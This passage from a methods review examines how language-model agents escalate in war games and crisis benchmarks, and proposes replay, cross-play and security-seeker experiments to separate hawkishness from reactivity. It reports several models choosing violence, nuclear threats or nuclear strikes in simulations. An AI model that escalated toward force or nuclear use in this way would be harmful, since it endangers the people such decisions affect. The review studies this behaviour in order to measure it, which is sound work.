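The conflict also remained after the goals were removed. An agent's remaining history could still include border tensions and old rivalries. Another variant told agents that they were free to choose any action they wanted. Rivera and colleagues describe this as play without pre-defined goals, but the change they print only adds that sentence, so the agents may still have seen their original goals. The researchers acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study games without conflicting goals.

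Military capacity changed in much the same way whether or not the agents had goals, so assigned goals do not seem necessary for the build-up, though they may explain some of GPT-3.5's violence. The agents may have armed because of the remaining history, because arms were cheap, or because the model tends to arm.

### Comparing goals and menus

Together, these studies give at least one example of each combination of goals and menus.

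| | No assigned goals | Assigned goals or a contest for territory |
|---|---|---|
| **Freeform moves** | League and Dawson, first two versions: no war | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear use |
| **Menu of moves** | Rivera and colleagues, no-goals variant: less violence from GPT-3.5, arming continued | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games |

The outcome on the right is worse in both rows. Freeform moves did not prevent nuclear use once Red had its objective, so the menu cannot be the whole explanation. But the bottom row compares different models playing different games with different numbers of states, and the top row comes from only a handful of runs. League and Dawson's experiment is still needed, and these results are a reason to run it.

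The evidence already rules out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that escalation depends on the game's objectives and not on the model's disposition. All five models in the eight-nation game received the same goals but behaved differently. In the neutral opening, GPT-4's states were never violent, while GPT-4-Base's often used nuclear weapons.

Elbaum and Panter likewise kept the states' objectives and changed other instructions. An instruction to think about de-escalation more than halved the average escalation score, cut violent actions by over 80 per cent and eliminated nuclear ones. A milder instruction, to balance objectives against the risk of an unwanted response, lowered the score by 28 per cent. Conflicting goals therefore do not fully determine how far a model escalates.

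However, the de-escalation instruction may have worked by giving every state a new goal. Elbaum and Panter note that the game doesn't measure whether states achieve their objectives, so it is unclear whether the calmer states found better ways to pursue their aims or stopped pursuing them.

### Experiments that change an agent's aims

*FAIRGAME* shows how to vary an agent's personality while keeping the model the same. The same model played both sides of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and each agent's prompt gave it a cooperative or a selfish personality. The experiment covered every pairing of the two personalities. Neither agent knew the other's personality or was told how likely it was to be cooperative or selfish, although the software can provide that probability.

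*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) does vary this knowledge, with agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma either aware or unaware of the opponent's personality. Penalties tended to fall over the rounds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which suggests growing cooperation. But agents could also learn from the record of play, so this trend alone does not show the effect of knowing the opponent's personality. The prisoner's dilemma also rewards exploiting a peaceful opponent, so recognising one can be a reason to defect.

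In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents write programs that play for them, and each can read its opponent's program before later rounds. This is close to the recognition that Kydd's argument requires, although a program reveals a strategy rather than the goal behind it. One of the three prompts told the agent to maximise its score and defend it, another added that it should cooperate whenever possible and had no interest in harming its opponent, and the third allowed it to mislead the opponent. All three kept the aim of a high score and mainly changed the acceptable means, and none described a player that wanted only to keep what it had.

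Two studies of international crises are closer to the subject, but they vary things other than assigned goals. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland's sovereignty and compares a baseline prompt with one that primes coercion. The size of the priming effect differed by model, and framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. Such framing can change what an agent considers acceptable without changing what its state wants.

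*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) changes only the language of the prompt. Two states compete for a resource called oranium by choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. The researchers wrote nine rounds of escalating history in advance, and each model decides only the tenth and last round. Because the history is fixed, it cannot have caused the differences in the models' choices between prompts.

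The same design could test the effect of goals. An experimenter could tell one group of agents to win the oranium and another to keep what they already hold, and give both groups the same nine-round history. However, the experimenter would have to remove the contest for oranium, because a state that has to win a resource is not a pure security seeker. A single decision also can't show a spiral, because the opponent never responds to it.

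### A game between two security seekers

A direct test would give both agents purely defensive goals and vary only what each knows about the other's goals. In one version, neither agent would know the other's goals. In another, each would read the other's instructions. In a third, each would also learn that the other had read its instructions. The third version is necessary because, as in the stag-hunt example, a state may attack a neighbour it trusts if it thinks the neighbour does not trust it.

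Escalation should fall as the agents learn more if uncertainty drives it, but should be about equal in all three versions if the model is unconditionally hawkish. Escalation that persists in the third version is harder to interpret, because the agents may not believe what they read or may still expect an attack for some other reason. Asking each agent to estimate the chance of an attack before it moves would help distinguish these cases.

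The rules of the game must not create conflict when the agents' instructions are defensive. An agent told only to protect its territory still has to compete if the lower bidder loses land each turn, as in Payne's games. It also has a reason to attack if striking a peaceful neighbour brings the highest payoff, as in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. Even a defensive goal can lead to conquest if the agent decides it needs a buffer zone, so the instructions should define safety as keeping the present border.

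The added information could also calm agents through its tone alone. To test this, the experimenter could give some agents an equally peaceful description of a distant state that plays no part in the game. If both descriptions reduced escalation equally, knowledge of the neighbour's goals would not be the cause.

The test would need about 42 games of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of war from 60 per cent without the information to 30 per cent with it. Four versions, including the one with the distant state, would take 168 games, which is within the few hundred that League and Dawson propose for their own experiment.

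In a fifth version, experimenters could falsely tell each agent that the other plans to expand. Both would still have only defensive goals, so any extra arming would come from what they believed about each other.

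## Comparing a model alone with models facing each other

After settling the model, the goals and the rules, an experimenter still has to decide what the agent will face, which could be anything from one written question to a human opponent. This choice determines how much of the feedback loop the experiment keeps.

| Set-up | Does the agent's move change what the opponent does next? | What the researcher controls |
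|---|---|---|
| One written dilemma | No, the agent moves only once | The whole situation |
| Scripted opponent | Only if the script is a response rule, such as tit for tat | Every move, or the rule behind it |
| Recorded opponent | No | Every move, taken from a real game |
| Self-play | Yes | The model on both sides |
| Cross-play | Yes | Which models meet |
| Human opponent | Yes | The agent's side and the scenario |

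### One question, one answer

A written dilemma describes a crisis and asks for a single decision. The researcher fixes everything the model reads, so if two models choose differently over many questions, the difference must come from the models. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 this way. Experts wrote 100 scenarios on each of four topics, including escalation, and the researchers varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. The models differed significantly only on escalation, where Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did.

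Gemini 1.5 Pro's place in the ranking depended on the options it was given. It was among the more escalatory models when it had to choose between force and no force, but when Jensen and colleagues added a threat of force as a middle option, it mostly chose that.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* is a successor from the same two organisations, the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. Eight newer models answered 9,514 prompts five times each. In the 76 escalation scenarios, ERNIE 4.5 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers, the lowest share, and GLM-4.7 did so in 23 per cent, the highest. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) gives only the combined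 figures, which a reader could easily mistake for rates of nuclear use.

When asked each question five times, models gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 24 per cent. A researcher who asked each question only once would have mistaken much of this variation for differences between models.

Neither benchmark measures reactivity, because neither varies the rival's actions while keeping the rest of the scenario the same. They mainly vary which country the model advises. That had a large effect in the nuclear benchmark, where models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The closest thing to a change in threat is an added sentence saying that the state's survival is in danger, but it is always followed by a sentence that raises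 a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike, adding the pair significantly increased the share of nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Those models may have been responding to the danger or to the suggestion of a strike.

### An opponent that follows a script

Comparing a model's play against a hostile script with its play against a peaceful one directly measures how much it reacts to its opponent, as the frozen opponents and repeated games in earlier sections showed. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used this design on people as well as models. In it, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since replaced, simulated teams of six in the same game, with 80 games for each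 configuration.

The game has two moves. In the first, a team sets rules of engagement, including how much freedom to give a new AI weapon. Whatever the team recommends, the president then uses the weapon, and a misfire causes Chinese casualties. In the second, the team plans a response after the researchers tell it either that China wants to escalate or that China wants to maintain the status quo. The researchers choose between these postures at random, so a team's earlier conduct can't have caused China's posture, and any difference in the response is a reaction to that posture. The posture had a significant effect on the experts and on both models, so all of them were reactive to some degree.

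This game also shows how far aggression carries over from one move to the next when no opponent has responded to it. GPT-4's teams were aggressive in the second move 99 per cent of the time after an aggressive first move, and 73 per cent after a de-escalatory one. For GPT-3.5 the figures were about 98 and 85 per cent, and for the experts about 90 and 67, with wide margins of error. In self-play, a researcher could mistake this persistence for a spiral. However, the high rates partly reflect the coding, which counts twelve of the fourteen options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering intelligence at home.

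The script's weakness is that it stays the same when players show restraint. A team that ordered its ships to hold fire at all costs faced the same misfire and the same Chinese actions as a team that opened fire. The game can test whether people and models react to hostility, but not whether their own caution would have prevented it.

### Replaying a recorded opponent

Scripts also tend to be crude. An opponent that becomes one step more hostile every turn may look unlike any rival the agent would really meet. A replay avoids this by taking the opponent's moves from a real game. The researcher lets two agents play, records all of one agent's moves, and then starts a fresh copy of the other from the first turn. The fresh copy sees the recorded moves one at a time and chooses its own, but its choices don't change the recording. Psychologists call a similar arrangement a yoked control.

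Of the controls, the replay best separates reaction from unconditional hawkishness, because influence can run only from the opponent to the agent. In live play, an opponent may be hostile because of something the agent did, so if both sides' hostility rises together, either side could be influencing the other. Fresh agents had no part in making the recordings, so if they escalate more against recordings of hostile opponents than against recordings of calm ones, they are reacting to the opponent. If they escalate equally against both, they are unconditionally hawkish.

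Simply comparing average escalation in live games and replays does not measure the effect of the loop. If a live game escalated badly and fresh agents escalate just as much against the recording, the loop may still have mattered. The recorded opponent became hostile partly in response to the original agent, so the recording already contains the loop's effects.

To measure the loop, the researcher has to change one of an agent's moves and see whether the opponent's reaction changes the agent's later moves. For example, two invented agents each play 2 plus half of the opponent's last move, on the earlier scale from 0 to 10. Left alone, they settle at 4. The researcher then makes one agent play 8 on the first turn, once in a live game and once against a recording of a calm opponent.

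| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live game, agent | 8 (forced) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Live game, opponent | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Replay, agent | 8 (forced) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Replay, opponent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the live game, the opponent answers with a 6, and the agent then plays 5 on turn 3. In the replay, the opponent does not react, and the agent plays 4. The feedback between the two sides therefore adds 1 point, a quarter of the 4-point provocation, because each side raises its move by half of the other's increase. If each side raised its move by more than the other's increase, the increases would grow with each exchange, which is Richardson's runaway condition.

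A replay can go wrong when the new agent acts differently from the original one. It might offer a truce on turn 4, but the recorded opponent will still invade on turn 5. The opponent then looks like an implacable aggressor, and the agent responds harshly to an invasion that a live opponent might never have launched. One remedy is to keep the whole original record, including the original agent's moves, and ask the model for a single decision at a time.

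A language model agent with no memory outside its prompt has the same chance of giving each answer whenever it reads the same text under the same settings, whether the text came from a live rival or a recording. A live opponent can therefore make such an agent more warlike only by changing the text it reads. If a benchmark fails to predict what a model does in play, this is probably because play leads to situations the benchmark's questions don't cover.

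Lorè and colleagues give an idea of how large that gap can be, although they studied messages between players of simple games, not hostility between states. They measured how often small models changed their action from one round to the next, with and without messages. They then took 20 games with messages from each condition, kept the histories unchanged, and asked the models to make each choice again with the latest message deleted. The table shows how much messages reduced switching, in percentage points.

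| Model | Live games | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 | 12.9 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 73.5 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5 | −0.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 8.3 | 4.4 |

Granite's behaviour changed greatly in live games, but the latest message made almost no difference to its next choice, so most of the effect must have built up over the game. The gap between these two results does not isolate the feedback loop, because earlier messages had already shaped play in the games that supplied the replayed histories, and an agent may also have been anchored by its own messages.

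In a further replay, Lorè and colleagues varied both the message and the partner's last action. A self-interested message made Gemma switch about 12 points more often than a message about mutual benefit did when the partner had just cooperated, but about 24 points less often when the partner had not. A written dilemma with the message but no history would not have shown this reversal.

### What self-play leaves out

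Self-play restores the feedback loop between agents, but each agent faces an opponent exactly as hawkish and reactive as itself, so the result combines the effects of hawkishness and reactivity. Cross-play, in which different models face each other, can separate these effects. Suppose two hypothetical models, Hawk and Dove, play themselves and each other, and a researcher records each side's average escalation score.

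| Model scored | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| **Dove** | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| **Average** | 6.5 | 4.5 | |

Hawk scores 4 points more than Dove on average, which is the effect of a player's own identity. The effect of the opponent's identity is smaller, with players scoring 2 points more against Hawk than against Dove. The opponent matters more for Dove, which scores 3 points more against Hawk than against another Dove, while Hawk scores only 1 point more against another Hawk than against Dove.

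The psychologist David Kenny and his colleagues developed the actor–partner interdependence model to separate the same influences in couples. For example, a husband's contentment may depend on both his own personality and his wife's. In that model's terms, the 4 points are the actor effect, the 2 points are the partner effect, and Dove's stronger response is an interaction between them.

Self-play would have produced only the 8 and the 2. The gap of 6 between them is the sum of the two effects, and many other combinations would give the same sum. Hawk might score 8 and Dove 2 against any opponent. Or both models might score 8 against Hawk and 2 against Dove, perhaps because Hawk sends insulting messages that the score doesn't count. Running more self-play games would not separate the two effects, because the player and the opponent always change together.

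Comparing Dove's 3-point increase with Hawk's 1-point increase also exaggerates how differently the two models react, because Dove's opponent changed more. When Hawk replaces Dove as the opponent, the opponent's score rises by 5 points for Dove (from 2 to 7) and by 3 points for Hawk (from 5 to 8). Dove therefore adds 0.6 points for each point its opponent's score rises, and Hawk adds about 0.33. Dove is still the more reactive model, but by a factor of less than two.

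If each model's score is a fixed amount plus a multiple of its opponent's score, the table gives fixed amounts of about 5.3 for Hawk (8 − 0.33 × 8) and 0.8 for Dove (2 − 0.6 × 2). The models' responses to each other would then account for about a third of the escalation between two Hawks and more than half of that between two Doves. Even in the same experiment, hawkishness would better explain Hawk's escalation, while the exchange would better explain Dove's.

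Almost any four scores would fit a rule of this kind, so the fit alone doesn't show that the rule is correct. One test would be to use a scripted opponent that does nothing hostile. If the rule is correct, Hawk should score about 5.3 against that opponent and Dove about 0.8.

Cross-play results also depend on which models take part. A moderate model will look hawkish among doves, for example, and its average changes whenever a new model joins. Testing every pairing soon requires many runs, since eight models make 36 pairings if each also plays itself.

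### Defence attachés against ChatGPT

When a model plays against a human, each side still reacts to the other, and the human may try things that no model would. But the researcher can't repeat the game with the same people and change only one thing, because they remember the first time.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a single game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. ChatGPT, which Wolfe lists as version 4.0, played Russia for five turns against fifteen defence attachés and military representatives from twelve NATO countries. The game's crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under military escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

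When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage and began deniable underwater operations. This looks like a strong reaction to Norway, but participants thought the model kept up the pressure "regardless of NATO's actions", and some of its behaviour seemed predetermined to them. Both impressions could be right if NATO's moves affected which tools the model used but hardly affected how hard it pushed. One game can't settle this, because nobody knows what the model would have done if Norway had held back.

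The prompt may have determined much of the model's behaviour in advance. It gave weights to Russian institutions and included a penalty for the risk of escalation. It also prescribed the reaction to force, with a NATO attack raising the defence ministry's weight by 0.1. Wolfe reports, however, that these small adjustments produced no meaningfully different patterns of behaviour. The model never made a direct nuclear threat, but Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty, so it is weak evidence that the model itself is restrained.

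The institute recorded both sides' moves, so it could still run a replay. Some fresh copies of the model could face NATO's moves from the original game, and others could face an edited record in which Norway does not try to board. If the model pushed equally hard in both versions, the participants' impression would be right.

### Whether restraint carries over into play

A model may look restrained in a benchmark and reckless in a game because the game involves more decisions. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of its escalation answers. If two copies each made twenty decisions like these, with the same 1.9 per cent chance each time and no reaction to each other, at least one would use a nuclear weapon in about 54 per cent of games (1 − 0.981⁴⁰). A fair comparison therefore has to use rates per decision rather than per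 game, and situations of similar severity.

GPT-5.2 took part in both the nuclear benchmark and Payne's nuclear crisis games. It rarely chose nuclear use in the benchmark's written dilemmas, yet it launched a nuclear strike in a game it was about to lose. However, that game also had a deadline and a contest for territory, so the live opponent may not explain the difference.

GPT-3.5 was more violent than GPT-4 in both kinds of test. When Lamparth and colleagues tested the models against a scripted China, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels in about 23 more games per hundred than GPT-4 did. Rivera and colleagues had each model play all eight nations in a simulation. GPT-3.5's states again committed more violence, and they count GPT-4 among the most escalation-averse models they tested. This is some evidence that a test without a live opponent can predict which model will escalate more,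 but two models would end up in the same order half the time by chance. It also doesn't show that such a test can predict how much either model will escalate.

The most closely matched comparison of lone and interacting models uses moral questions. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) put 90 moral questions to six models, first alone and then in groups of six that discussed each question for four rounds. The lone models were also told in their prompt that they were in a group, so the wording stayed the same and the main difference was the discussion. For most models, the group's answers differed from the ones the model gave alone, and the groups' answers sometimes moved towards the ends of the scale.

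However, a lone model answered only once, while group members had four rounds to reconsider. To separate the effect of interacting with other models from the effect of reconsidering, Erisken and colleagues would have needed to have lone models reread and revise their own answers four times. The groups also usually converged on a shared answer, whereas rival states have no reason to agree.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) also tests a single agent and a pair. Its 500-run study covers escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a failing course of action. The paired agents are colleagues who exchange three rounds of messages before a decision. They may talk each other into a bad investment, but neither threatens the other.

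None of these studies puts one model through the same conflict both alone and against a live opponent.

### The missing experiment

The experiment needs a scenario in which two states with defensive goals can arm, threaten, attack or hold back for about ten turns. The same model would run every agent from the same prompt, and no agent could tell whether its opponent was live. The experiment would have four groups of games.

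| | No forced move | One forced hostile move on turn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Live opponent** | Ordinary self-play | The opponent can answer the provocation |
| **Recorded opponent** | The recordings come from ordinary self-play | The opponent cannot answer |

In the bottom row, any lasting effect of the forced move comes from the agent's tendency to continue as it began. In the top row, the opponent's responses also contribute, so the difference between the two effects measures what the loop between the agents contributes. Each replay should use a different recording, because two hundred replays of one game would mostly show how the model responds to that particular opponent.

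With the invented agents from the replay example, the loop adds 1 point on turn 3. If scores on a given turn vary between games with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the number of games needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that point, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² / 1² ≈ 196

or about 800 games in all. That is more than the few hundred that League and Dawson propose for their experiment on goals, because a provocation shrinks each time an agent passes it on. If each side passed on a third instead of a half, less than half a point would return, and the experiment would need about five times as many games.

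Telling hawkishness from reactivity takes far fewer games. With the same spread, 98 games against hostile recordings and 98 against calm ones would be enough to detect a difference of 1 point. Lorè and colleagues ran 100 games for each of their conditions, so a test of this size is practical.

Adding a second model would allow the actor–partner analysis. About 75 games of each pairing would be enough to detect the 2-point difference between Dove's reaction and Hawk's, even if the two scores within a game always rose and fell together. The first model's ordinary self-play games already cover one pairing, so the second model's self-play and the mixed games would add 150 games, bringing the total to about 950.

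The live games would also provide material for a better single-model test. The researcher could find the turns where agents began to threaten or attack, and give other models the record up to that point as a written dilemma. Jensen and colleagues turned to written scenarios because simulations are too cumbersome to repeat for every new model, and questions drawn from live games would also be easier to repeat. For each record, the researcher could write a second version in which the rival's last move was peaceful. Comparing a model's choices in the two versions would show whether it chooses force only when provoked.
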